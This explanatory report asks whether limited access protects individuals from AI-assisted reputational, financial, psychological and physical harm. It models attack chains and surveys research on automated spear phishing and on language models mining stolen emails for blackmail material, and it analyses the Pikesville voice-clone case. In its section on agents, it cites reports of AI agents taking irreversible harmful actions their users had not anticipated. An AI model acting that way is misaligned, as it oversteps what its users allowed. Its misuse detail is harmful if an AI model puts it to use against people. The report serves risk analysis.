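# How Hard It Is to Harm One Person with AI: Access Bottlenecks in Reputational, Financial, Psychological and Physical Harm

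## The argument that access protects individuals, and the four kinds of harm

People can use artificial intelligence (AI) to harm a particular person. Language models write scam messages and threats, voice-cloning programs imitate a relative or colleague, and image generators turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks using a browser, an email account or other software, can do parts of this work with little supervision. The harm may be reputational, psychological, financial or physical. Below, the target is the person an act is meant to harm, and the attacker is the person using AI, or the AI agent, that starts the harm.

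Some sceptics doubt that smarter AI makes this much worse. They argue that someone who wants to hurt a neighbour already has plenty of ideas but lacks access to the neighbour, leverage over somebody, or a person willing to carry out the act, and that a better language model would not help him get any of these.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the access argument runs:

1. Harming a chosen person takes access to the target, leverage over the target or over somebody else, and execution of the final act.
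2. Intelligence supplies none of these directly.
3. So more intelligent AI adds little danger to individuals.

No author seems to have published the argument about individuals in quite this form. It is a reconstruction, and its parts come from a debate about how fast AI will change the economy and whether it could take over the world.

The most developed source for this argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity. They think the focus should be on power, meaning "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, quotes this passage in order to dispute it. Restating their thesis in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain between capability and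 impact. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, where no improvement to its design can remove them. Locked doors and bank fraud desks are limits of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that the parts of a workflow that AI takes over are rarely the bottlenecks. Most of the access argument is the same claim applied to crime.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replies that talk of power obscures the importance of large gaps in intelligence. Nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, it argues, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and a gap that wide matters for any prediction. The group also expects very capable systems to work on the bottlenecks themselves, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. Its argument depends on superintelligence, which an attacker with one victim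 in mind doesn't need, so settling this dispute could still leave open whether access bottlenecks protect individuals.

Earlier sceptics of AI takeover made the same point. Nintil's blog essay *Set Sail For Fail?* collects several of their arguments and answers each. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that without human cooperation a superintelligence would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". The essayist Maciej Cegłowski argued that such a system would have no ready way to coerce anyone. *Set Sail For Fail?* replies to Cegłowski that the system could bribe or convince one person to hire thugs.

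This is a weak plan for conquering the world, but it is adequate for hurting one person. An attacker who targets an individual instead of humanity gains less but also faces smaller obstacles, such as a front door instead of an army. A sceptic who is right about takeover could therefore still be wrong about harm to individuals.

The argument also has a logical gap, because a harm can require access that is easy to get. In those cases, help with knowledge and skill can still matter a great deal. The conclusion follows only if attackers run short of access, leverage and execution well before they run short of knowledge and skill. This is an empirical claim that may be true of some harms and false of others.

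The history of bomb-making is the best evidence for this argument. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that bomb-making manuals circulated freely for decades without a surge in sophisticated attacks, because carrying out an attack remained hard. The paper calls this the execution gap and warns that AI agents could begin to bridge it.

*Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (Veitch, Shem and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against this argument. It examines 257 privacy incidents in American, British and Australian news reports from 2024. Many of the attacks on individuals took few resources and little technical skill, so access cannot have been very scarce, at least for those attackers. But the news reports cover harms that happened, so the sample leaves out attackers who gave up because they couldn't find an address. The finding also doesn't show that AI would have helped,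 since attackers who succeeded with little skill may have had little use for more.

### Access, leverage, execution and follow-through

Citron and Solove (2022), in an article on privacy harms, recount an American court case that illustrates these terms. Liam Youens paid Docusearch, a data broker, for information about Amy Boyer, including her employer's address. Docusearch hired someone who phoned Boyer, lied about the reason for the call, and got the address from her. Youens then went to her workplace and killed her.

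- Access is a working route to whatever the attacker must reach for the harm to happen: the target's attention, audience, money, data or body. Youens had it once he knew where Boyer worked.
- Leverage is something the attacker holds that makes the target or a third party act, such as a secret, a threat, money or authority. Youens's fee set the broker to work.
- Execution is carrying out the final act that injures the target. Here it was the killing.
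- Follow-through is everything the attacker must still do after the content or plan exists. Youens, with his mind made up, still had to find Boyer, travel to her and act.

The harm chain is the whole sequence from choosing a target to the injury. Follow-through is part of this chain and includes execution and often some of the work of gaining access.

A stranger got the address by telling a plausible lie over the telephone, which takes no physical presence and is the sort of thing a language model with a cloned voice can attempt. The case therefore gives the sceptics less support than it seems to, even though the harm depended on having the address. Their argument relies heavily on the word "directly" in its second premise. Intelligence is not the same as access, but it helps with talking, searching and pretending, which are how people gain access.

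An attacker can obtain execution the same way. Citron and Solove describe a man who in 2009 placed an online advertisement with his former girlfriend's photograph, inviting violent men to respond. More than 160 people did. He sent one of them her address and a false account of her wishes, and that man raped her at knifepoint. The former boyfriend never went near the house. He recruited the other man with a few text messages as a proxy, a person or device that performs a step for the attacker, knowingly or not. No AI was involved, and the former boyfriend already had the photograph and the address, which a stranger would have had to find. Still, the case makes it hard to maintain that an attacker cannot recruit someone through messages to carry out physical harm.

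Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, most people with a grudge are not trained persuaders, so a tool that only brought them up to that standard would help them considerably.

### Four kinds of harm

Veitch and colleagues define harm broadly, as whatever impairs an entity's ability to function and exist as it otherwise would. Citron and Solove offer the most useful scheme for classifying harms. American courts often dismiss privacy suits for lack of a recognisable injury, and Citron and Solove wanted them to see how many injuries there are. Their scheme lists seven kinds of harm: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship.

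Four of the seven serve here, with "financial" in place of "economic".

| Kind | The injury | What the attacker has to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Reputational | Others think worse of the target, and may act on it | An audience whose opinion matters to the target |
| Psychological | Fear, distress or disturbance of mind | The target's attention |
| Financial | Loss of money, or of the value of something owned | The target's money, or someone who controls it |
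| Physical | Bodily injury or death | The target's body |

The right-hand column is an addition to the typology. The access argument depends on it because reaching an audience is very different from reaching a mind, a bank balance or a body, and those three also differ greatly from each other.

Autonomy harm, one of the three kinds left out, includes coercion, which the Open University's *Privacy Harms* describes as constraining someone's freedom of choice or behaviour. Coercion is itself an injury, but in a harm chain it is mostly a means to another harm, as when a blackmailer forces a payment.

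Citron and Solove wrote their typology for privacy violations, but much AI-assisted harm doesn't violate privacy in the usual sense. The faked recording of a Maryland school principal, for example, disclosed no secret, because the words in it were invented. The four categories still apply to such cases.

Researchers in computer security reached nearly the same list from different material. Agrafiotis, Nurse and colleagues, in *A taxonomy of cyber-harms* (2018), surveyed the literature, news reports and incident databases and grouped the effects of cyber-attacks under five themes: physical or digital, economic, psychological, reputational, and social or societal. Lawyers and security researchers both arrived at the same four headings, which is mild evidence that the headings are sensible. The taxonomy fits organisations better than people, though. According to the University of Kent's *At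 least 57 negative impacts from cyber-attacks*, the reputational theme includes losing key staff and damaging relations with customers, which are problems for companies. The physical theme includes both loss of life and damage to infrastructure. For an individual, physical and digital harm need separate categories, because wiping someone's laptop and breaking their arm require quite different kinds of access.

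No list of harms is complete. Participants in *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025), a study of privacy incidents people had experienced, described harms missing from Citron and Solove's scheme, including a loss of psychological safety. In this report, that loss counts as psychological harm.

One act can cause several kinds of harm. Veitch and colleagues cite a 2021 incident in which a media organisation bought phone-app data from a broker and used it to work out that a Wisconsin priest had visited gay bars. The damage to his reputation led him to resign his post.

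Doxing, the publication of personal details so that others can find and harass someone, is a more awkward case for the sceptic. Citron and Solove call it a fusion of two harms, the risk of physical injury and the fear that comes with that risk. In one case, an anti-abortion group published the details of doctors who performed abortions. Several of the doctors were murdered, and others on the list sued because they feared for their safety. The court sided with them. The doctors who sued had not been physically attacked, but they had already suffered psychological harm. An obstacle that prevents one injury may therefore do nothing to prevent another caused by the same act.

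### AI as a person's tool and AI as the actor

The access argument means different things depending on who or what the attacker is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates misuse, where a person has the bad intent, from misalignment, where the AI system does, because the two need different defences.

When a person uses AI as a tool, the right measure is what *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) calls harmful capability uplift, the marginal advantage a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. Uplift need not include access, because the attacker may already have it. A former partner knows the address and the passwords, and a colleague is in the group chat. In such cases the second premise of the access argument can be true and still give the target no protection, since the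 AI only has to supply the skill the attacker lacks. It is harder to say how much uplift AI provides in practice. The same paper finds few experiments that measure it, and the leading AI companies' promises to track it concern biological and other mass-casualty weapons and major cyber-attacks.

An AI agent acting on its own has no former partner or colleagues through whom it could reach a victim. It starts with whatever access its developer or user gave it, perhaps to an inbox, a browser and a means of payment. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat capability, autonomy and access as separate conditions for danger from autonomous AI, but point out that people can do severe harm by misusing systems with very little autonomy. Developers can also restrict what an agent may do without making it less intelligent, an option included in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus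 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The same document records early incidents in which agents took irreversible harmful actions that their users had not anticipated. The argument that limited access protects individuals is therefore stronger for agents than for human attackers, but only while people limit what they connect agents to.

A thought experiment by the blogger Curtis Yarvin falls between the two. Yarvin asks whether a supervillain could take over the world by following a superintelligent adviser's instructions, and concludes that he could not. Nintil objects that a person carrying out a machine's plan is slow and has to coordinate with others, while a system carrying out its own plan avoids both problems. Harm to individuals is more likely to involve a mixture, in which a person supplies the grudge and the target's details and an agent does the tedious work.

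### How tightly a bottleneck binds

A bottleneck is the step that limits the whole chain, so that improving the other steps changes little. Its severity is how much that step lowers the chance of success or raises the cost. Severity here does not refer to how bad the injury is, so a petty fraud may face a more severe bottleneck than a murder.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports expert estimates of how much AI would help at each stage of breaking into a computer network, and these show the difference. The experts gave attackers a 70% chance of gaining higher permissions on a machine without AI, which left AI little to add. But they thought that spreading from one machine to the rest of the network depended on how the owner had built it, and that no level of AI capability would overcome a properly divided network. That would make spreading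 a tight bottleneck, a step that stays hard however capable the attacker becomes, though this 2025 opinion may not last.

How hard it is to gain access also depends on who is attacking whom. A stranger on another continent who wants to injure a judge would have serious difficulty getting physical access, but the judge's husband already has it. Any general claim that the need for access protects people therefore has to specify which attackers it protects them from.

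The sceptics' examples come mostly from the physical world. Pinker borrowed an example about the difficulty of manufacturing microprocessors, Yarvin wrote about rocket test stands, and the evidence on the execution gap concerns bombs. All of these require someone to move physical materials, whereas a rumour needs only listeners and a threat needs only to reach its target. This report therefore needs to test whether the access argument holds for all four harms, or whether its supporters have wrongly extended an argument about physical harm to the other three.

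## How one hard step limits a whole chain of harm

A harm chain can fail at any step, and every step takes time or money. AI can therefore help an attacker by making an attempt more likely to succeed or by reducing the time or money it takes. A step that AI can't improve limits both kinds of help, but the limit is calculated differently for each.

### The chance that every step succeeds

A hypothetical scam has three steps, all of which have to work. The attacker has a 90% chance of learning enough about the target, then an 80% chance of getting a reply to a message, then a 5% chance of getting any money. The scam's overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05, or 3.6%. If AI made the first two steps certain, that chance would rise only to 5%.

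For a chain of steps s₁ to sₙ, the general rule is:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor is the chance of a step working once the earlier ones have worked. No factor is larger than 1, so the product can't exceed its smallest factor. This is the access argument in mathematical form. If a stranger has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting near the target, better planning can't raise his overall chance of success above that.

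Even when one step is weak, the others still matter, because doubling the chance of success at any step doubles the chance that the whole chain succeeds. The possible gain is smaller for steps that already work often. A step that works 80% of the time can improve by a factor of 1.25 at most, while one that works 2% of the time could improve by a factor of 50. AI can therefore greatly help someone who can't write a passable letter in the target's language, but a fluent professional fraudster gains almost nothing from the same tool.

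### The saving in effort

For effort, the standard formula is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show how far extra processors could speed up a program. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work that people do with AI. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, S stays below 1/(1 − p), because the share of the work that isn't sped up still takes as long as before. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives the example of a tool that does a fifth of the work 20 times faster. The whole job gets only 1.235 times faster, and an infinitely fast tool would raise that to 1.25.

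The hours in this example are made up. An attacker spends 10 hours researching the target, 10 hours making the content and 1 hour delivering it, and AI makes the first two steps 100 times faster. A second version of the example adds a 200-hour physical step, such as travelling to the target's town and waiting for an opportunity.

| Step | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 | 0.1 |
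| Content | 10 | 0.1 |
| Delivery | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **21** | **1.2** |
| Physical step | 200 | 200 |
| **Total with the physical step** | **221** | **201.2** |

AI saves 19.8 hours of work in both attacks, which cuts the total by a factor of 17.5 in the first and about 1.1 in the second. The saving hardly matters in the second attack, but in the first it is nearly the whole job, and someone who would never have spent three working days on a grudge might well spend an hour.

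Even in the first case, delivery becomes the new bottleneck. Its share of the total time rises from 5% to 83%, so a further tenfold improvement in the AI would cut the total only from 1.2 hours to 1.02.

Romance-baiting scams, in which a supposed lover or friend builds trust over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment, give a rough real-world value for p. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and mapped the staff of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. Of these staff, 87% made first contact and built trust by text. The other 13% handled the final extraction of money, laundering, management and technical work. If headcount is a fair measure of effort, AI that did all the texting without human labour would cut the total labour by a factor of about 7.7.

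Headcount is a poor guide to cost, though. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than language models. The formula also leaves out changes in quality. In a week-long experiment, 22 volunteers each chatted with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI. 46% installed a harmless app when the AI asked them to, and 18% did when the human asked. The human partners had only six hours' training, so real scammers might have done better, but AI may make this step more likely to succeed as well as cheaper.

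Amdahl's law gives an upper limit on the speedup, and the actual speedup can be smaller. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that adding agents to a team barely sped up tasks whose steps had to be done in order. Even on tasks that were easy to divide, the speedup fell well short of Amdahl's limit.

A well-known reply to Amdahl, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* attributes to John Gustafson, is that people can use extra speed to do more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner. In the first version of the example, a scammer with 21 hours can now attack 17 people instead of one. That is less useful to an attacker who cares about only one person, but it matters a great deal to criminals who pick their victims for profit.

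### Why most people escaped targeted attacks

Putting effort into each victim used to be a losing strategy for criminals after money. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares two imaginary attackers, Carl and Klara. Carl's attacks scale like bulk spam, so doubling the number of people he attacks less than doubles his costs. Klara puts effort into each person, so attacking twice as many people costs her twice as much. For both, income is N × Y × V, where N is the number of people attacked, Y is the share who fall for it, and V is the average amount each victim loses.

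Herley took a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800, and assumed that it broke even. If Klara spends one hour of minimum-wage effort on each person, $2,800 pays for her to target 386 people. Carl reaches about 900,000 times as many. Klara's messages will work better. In one experiment that Herley cites, personalised phishing (messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password) succeeded 72% of the time, against 16% for the generic kind. But that 4.5-fold advantage is far too small to make up for Carl's greater reach. Carl couldn't afford to personalise his emails either, because the extra cost had to stay below $0.00002 per email.

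Klara's remaining option is to target people she can recognise as worth far more than average. Herley puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%, so Klara ignores almost everybody. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally give access to a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names costs far more than the names are worth.

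In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley adds the cost of finding victims. Suppose an attack would be profitable against one person in 10,000, but the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off. The attacker must then find a visible trait that is 500 times more common among the profitable victims than among everyone else. Attacks that require being physically close to the victim are even worse for the attacker, because getting close to a million people costs vastly more than getting close to one.

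This explains much of why careless people usually come to no harm online, but Herley restricts the argument to attackers who want money. It doesn't explain why anyone would be safe from a personal enemy. A man who hates his brother-in-law already has a victim in mind, and he doesn't compare the expected return with that of spam. The article mentions the journalist Mat Honan, who lost his Twitter account and the contents of several devices to attackers who spent hours on him. Herley doubts that they could have made money from it, but the same attack would have been a success for someone who wanted to hurt Honan.

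### When AI does the work on each victim

Klara's problem was the hour she spent on each person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that researched a person online, then wrote and sent them a tailored email. They divided 101 volunteers into four groups. 54% of the people who received the tool's emails clicked a link, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Doing the research and writing by hand took about 34 minutes per person, while the tool did it for about four cents.

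At the minimum wage implied by Herley's figures, 34 minutes of work costs around $4, so the tool was roughly 100 times cheaper. With the same $2,800, Klara could now write to 70,000 people instead of 386. But AI hasn't made her attacks as cheap as spam. Carl still reaches 5,000 times as many people, and four cents per email is 2,000 times more than he could afford to spend on personalising one.

Targets may not need to be wealthy. If each email costs four cents, one victim in 10,000 who loses $400 would cover the cost, and many ordinary people have $400. This calculation leaves out any work after the click, which could cost more than the emails. Heiding's volunteers had also stated their university and field when they signed up, which made them easier to research than strangers would be.

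Attackers have had to choose between hitting millions of people crudely and studying one valuable target closely, because close study took human time. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) expect language models to remove that choice. They gave models half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Without human help, a model found that an executive was having an affair with a colleague, a secret a blackmailer could use. In a related test on the same emails, searching for passwords and card numbers cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest models, or well under a dollar per employee. Older software cost $1.50 in total but found about half as many passwords.

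The experiment's starting assumption supports the sceptic, because the attacker has already broken into the victim's computer before AI turns this access into leverage. Carlini and colleagues also judged some of their attacks too expensive for wide use in 2025, though they expected falling prices to change that. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research prototype for extortion that cost about 70 cents a run, and predicts that criminals will start to find small victims worth attacking.

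So AI weakens the protection that Herley described, most of all for harms that an attacker can complete online, while standing outside someone's house still takes as much time and effort as it did before.

### How researchers look for bottlenecks

No one can tell from a formula which step is the hard one. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to identify it for cyber-attacks. They began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in such attacks and drew up seven typical patterns, including phishing. They then divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective.

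To find out which phases of an attack were hardest, Rodriguez and colleagues chose thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax data breach. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how many working days and how much direct spending each phase would take if a moderately skilled colleague had to repeat the attack without AI. The experts commented on each other's estimates and could revise their own. The researchers counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

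Weaponisation, which means preparing the malicious program or message, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. These phases correspond to content and research in the worked example, and AI already helps with both. But if AI cut the resources needed for both to zero, the other phases would still need nearly half of the original total, so by Amdahl's law the resources for the average attack would fall only by a factor of about 2.2.

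The 10% rule is looser than the everyday idea of a bottleneck, since one attack can have several. It also measures effort but not failure, so it would miss a phase that is quick to try but rarely works. The cases are disasters that struck power grids, hospitals and large companies, and nobody would need to repeat them to ruin one person. Estimating how much effort each phase takes without AI, then asking where AI reduces it, should work just as well for a smear or a stalking campaign, though the percentages probably don't carry over.

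*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* puts numbers on both the chance of success and the frequency of attacks. It covers nine types of attack and multiplies four things for each: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success follows the product rule, and the ratio of that chance with AI to the chance without it is the efficacy uplift. The change in the number of attacks is the volume uplift:

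Volume uplift = (attempts per attacker with AI × attackers with AI) / (attempts per attacker without AI × attackers without AI)

If AI leads ten times as many people to try something, and each tries five times as often, the volume uplift is 50. If the chance of success stays the same, there will be 50 times as many victims. AI can therefore add considerable danger without making the hardest step any easier, because the access argument concerns only what happens within one attempt.

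Phishing by amateurs and data breaches by slightly more skilled attackers had the largest volume uplifts. Attempts per attacker were never the main reason for a rise in risk, partly because more attempts attract more police attention and need more infrastructure. These results are tentative. Language models playing the part of experts supplied most of the estimates, and nine human experts expected much larger increases in the one scenario they also assessed. The paper counts only financial losses and advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

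### Where the model can mislead

The product rule is exact when each factor is the probability of completing a step given that the earlier steps succeeded. People often multiply overall averages instead, and the result can be badly wrong. Suppose 10% of possible attackers could manage each of three steps, and they are the same people each time because they know the target. Then one in ten could complete the whole chain, but multiplying the averages gives one in a thousand. This mistake will usually make the target look safer than they are, because people who know somebody's address also tend to know their habits and have their phone number.

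Dependence can also work against the attacker. A clumsy first message may alert the target, who then ignores a better one.

If an attempt has a 1% chance of success and takes almost no time or money, an attacker who tries it on 100 unconnected people has a 63% chance of succeeding with at least one. An unreliable AI is good enough for this. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a tenth of attempts fail because the model made something up, the attacker loses only a tenth of the value. A hundred attempts on the same person are much less promising, because the target learns, and so may the target's bank, friends or local police. If every attempt includes the 200-hour physical step, a hundred attempts would take about ten years of full-time work.

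Attackers can also get around a hard step by trying another method. If two independent methods have a 30% and a 20% chance of working, an attacker who tries both has a 44% chance of success (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* treats this separately from a case where the attacker can try only one method, and so has at most a 30% chance. Cheap AI labour can let an attacker who could have tried only one method try both, even if it makes neither method more likely to work.

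Finally, an attacker may be able to buy the hard step. A trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a trading website, including its source code, cost little more than $200, and Amy Boyer's killer bought her work address from a data broker. Suppose the attacker in the worked example pays someone else to do the 200-hour physical step, and finding that person takes five hours. The attacker's own work is then 26 hours without AI, down from 221, and 6.2 hours with it. AI now cuts his work to about a quarter, whereas it made almost no difference when he did the physical step himself. The remaining obstacles are the price and the risk that the person he approaches goes to the police.

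## The faked recording of a Maryland school principal, step by step

In January 2024, Eric Eiswert lost his post as principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, over a recording less than a minute long. In it, a voice like his insulted Black students, Jewish parents and members of his staff. Three months later, police announced that the recording was fake and arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. Court records and local reporters have since documented almost every step, so the case gives a fairly complete harm chain for a real attack on one person. It at first seems to weaken the access argument, because Darien appears to have done very little once the recording existed.

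### The quarrel

Darien became athletic director in 2023 and soon clashed with Eiswert. Lake's *A school principal faced threats after being accused of offensive language*, which draws on a sworn police statement, reports that Darien fired a coach without approval and that Eiswert then asked other administrators to watch him more closely. In December 2023 Eiswert was investigating a payment that Darien had authorised to his roommate, the junior varsity basketball coach, supposedly for helping with girls' soccer. The Baltimore Banner, a local newspaper, put the sum at $1,916. Eiswert found that the roommate had never helped with soccer. Eiswert had also spoken to Darien about not renewing his contract.

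Prosecutors charged Darien with theft but dropped the charge in his plea deal, according to CBS News' *Baltimore man accused of framing school principal with an AI racist deepfake*, so no court ruled on the payment.

AI played no part in this step. Darien targeted Eiswert because of their quarrel, and police believed he wanted to discredit Eiswert before Eiswert could get rid of him.

### Making the recording

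Early reporting on the tools was confused. Pereira (2024), in *Baltimore high school athletic director used AI to create fake racist audio*, repeated a police claim that Darien had made the recording with chatbots from OpenAI and Microsoft. Price (2024) reported in the Baltimore Sun that an employee who searched the school network's records found that Darien had used such tools three times, the last time on 15 January, the day before the clip went out. Darien may have drafted the script with a chatbot, but nobody has shown that he did.

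Detectives learned more once they got into Darien's phone. Segelbaum and Griffith (2025), in the Baltimore Banner article *Life will never be the same*, report the statement of facts that a prosecutor read in court in April 2025. Darien had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", bought a subscription to a voice-cloning website and uploaded audio of a private conversation with Eiswert in the principal's office in 2023. His phone held two recordings of that conversation, according to WMAR's *Disgraced ex Pikesville High athletic director sentenced for using AI*. Such sites turn typed text into speech in the cloned voice. Someone then edited the resulting audio and added background noise to make it sound more natural.

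The fake recording probably took a few hours to make and cost a few dollars. Kushner (2024), in *Welcome to Fakesville*, paid $11 to clone his own voice on a commercial site. After a few minutes he could make the clone say whatever he typed, though the results were middling at first. Siwei Lyu, who runs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, told The Baltimore Banner that he didn't think the maker of the Pikesville clip had put much effort into it.

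AI made the biggest difference at this step. Catalin Grigoras, a forensic audio analyst at the University of Colorado Denver, testified that a person could in principle have pieced together such a speech by hand. This would have taken vast amounts of recorded speech and a great deal of time, according to Berman's *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio*. The athletic director had only two recordings of one conversation and little time before his contract lapsed.

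The words mattered as well as the voice. BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community* points to school jargon such as "grade-level expectations" and to staff names that only people close to the school would know. The speaker addresses someone called Kathy, whom listeners took to be the assistant principal, Kathryn Albert. He also promises to get rid of "DJ", Darien's nickname, which made Darien look like one of the people the principal had wronged.

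### One email, then the public

At about 10 p.m. on 16 January, an account in the name of TJ Foust emailed the clip to three members of staff under the subject line "Pikesville Principal — Disturbing Recording". The recipients were Darien himself and two teachers whom police described as his friends.

One teacher told police that Darien and the other recipient had phoned to tell her to check her email. The other recipient sent the clip to news organisations, to the civil rights group NAACP, and to a student "who she knew would rapidly spread the message", as police put it. The voice on the recording had insulted this recipient too, and Price reports that the recipient had her own professional dispute with Eiswert and was already planning to leave.

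The clip appeared on social media about 30 minutes after the email. The next day, an Instagram account that covers crime in Baltimore posted it to about 250,000 followers. At 5 p.m., the activist DeRay McKesson, a former pupil of Eiswert's, shared it with 900,000 people on X and called for the principal to be fired. Within hours, one version was nearing two million views, about 60 times the population of Pikesville. Taipei Times (2024) reported that McKesson later admitted the clip had fooled him, but Kushner found his post still online that August.

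Some people tried to check the recording. Alfie Malone, a Baltimore postman and podcaster, told the BBC that he looked up genuine recordings of Eiswert, thought the clip sounded the same, and shared it. That comparison might catch a human impersonator, but it is nearly useless against a clone made from the target's own voice. Malone also said the clip felt true because it matched the racism he had experienced at school and at work.

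### The harm

The school system removed Eiswert at once. Death threats arrived the same day. One sender wrote to Eiswert that the world would be better with him "on the other side of the dirt". By 8 p.m. on 17 January, 22 hours after the email, a detective was at his door with officers who would stay to guard the family.

The damage spread beyond the principal. Angry callers tied up the school's front desk, and parents with ordinary business struggled to get through. Teachers believed the recording was real and feared that someone had hidden microphones around the building, and one staff member started making sensitive calls from a parked car.

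Albert, the supposed other party to the conversation, sued Darien and the school system in June 2026. According to The Baltimore Banner, she alleges that people called for her resignation and threatened her online, that she installed security cameras and her husband slept with a baseball bat nearby, and that the top search results for her name still concern the clip. Her claims have not gone to trial, but they suggest that a fake aimed at one person can harm anyone it mentions.

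### Clearing his name

Eiswert told detectives on the first day that the recording was an AI fake and that he suspected Darien. His union publicly backed him within days, but when the Banner's education reporter published the claim of fakery, many readers took it for an excuse. The union says it gave the school district a forensic analysis within 48 hours, according to WMAR's *Former Pikesville principal sues Baltimore County school system*. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, later defended the district's long silence by saying it could not confirm whether the recording was real.

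Experts disagreed about whether the recording was AI-generated. Lyu's laboratory ran the clip through five detection programs. Four rated it AI-generated with 99% certainty and the fifth with 74%. But Sood, of the voice-security company Pindrop, published an analysis concluding with 97% confidence that the speech was not AI-generated, although somebody had doctored it. The statement of facts shows that AI did generate the speech, so Sood's confident conclusion was wrong on that point.

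Police said in April 2024 that Grigoras had found traces of AI-generated content, but at a court hearing in January 2025, as Berman recounts, he could not say that AI had made the clip. Adding background noise was a crude edit, but he explained that it covered small details that might have identified the method. He could still show that the clip was not a straightforward recording of a person talking. It had six major breaks in the sound, and the voice went on for 44 seconds without a breath, while an adult breathes every three to five seconds.

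Police identified Darien through ordinary detective work. Google's records tied the TJ Foust account to an internet address registered to his grandmother and a recovery phone number registered to him. Police arrested him on 25 April 2024. They had seized his phone in March but needed nine months to open it, so the direct evidence of voice cloning emerged long after public attention had faded.

On 28 April 2025, Darien entered an Alford plea to a single charge of disturbing school operations, meaning he accepted that prosecutors could prove their case but did not admit guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail, out of a possible six. His 20-year federal sentence in November 2026, reported in CBS News' *Former Baltimore County athletic official gets 20 years in prison*, was for unrelated crimes. Maryland legislators considered a ban on AI impersonation in 2025 but did not pass it,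 according to Newsday.

Eiswert became principal of a middle school in the same county in the summer of 2024. He sued the school system and Darien the following January and settled that autumn on undisclosed terms, The Baltimore Banner reported. This restored his career, at least in part, but his reputation seems harder to repair. The judge who sentenced Darien said that a "good section of the community" would always see Eiswert differently, whether he deserved it or not. One local woman spoke to the BBC for several minutes as if the clip were real, until her husband reminded her that it wasn't. She said she was still angry about it.

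### How little Darien had to do afterwards

Once the clip existed, Darien's known part in spreading it was one email and, if the teacher's account is right, a phone call. Amy Boyer's killer, by comparison, had to buy her work address and travel there. In Pikesville, the teacher, the student, the Instagram account and McKesson acted as proxies, and the school system did much of the damage to Eiswert's career by using its ordinary power to remove a principal.

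Darien may not have deceived everyone who gave this help. According to Kennedy, Eiswert accused two teachers and the district's human resources specialists in his lawsuit of helping to make the clip go viral. The case was settled, so no court decided what the teachers knew. If either knew the clip was fake, the attack relied on an accomplice, whom a stranger would find much harder to recruit.

Even on the simpler account, Darien had little follow-through to do, partly because his job had already given him access and knowledge he could use. He had sat in Eiswert's office with a phone, he knew the names and quarrels of the staff, and he knew whom to email. He also had a grievance of his own.

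### What an outsider could replace

The voice sample is the easiest of these to do without. The Baltimore Banner pointed out that getting one would not have been difficult, since a three-minute video of Eiswert had been online since 2018. One minute of audio can be enough for a $5-a-month tool. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley who examined the clip for the police, told AFP that 30 seconds is enough. If the Consumer Federation of America is right in its complaint against Speechify, one of the companies that sell voice cloning, these companies do not reliably stop strangers from using it. A clone built from a formal speech might sound less like a man complaining in private, but Malone compared the fake with public recordings and was satisfied.

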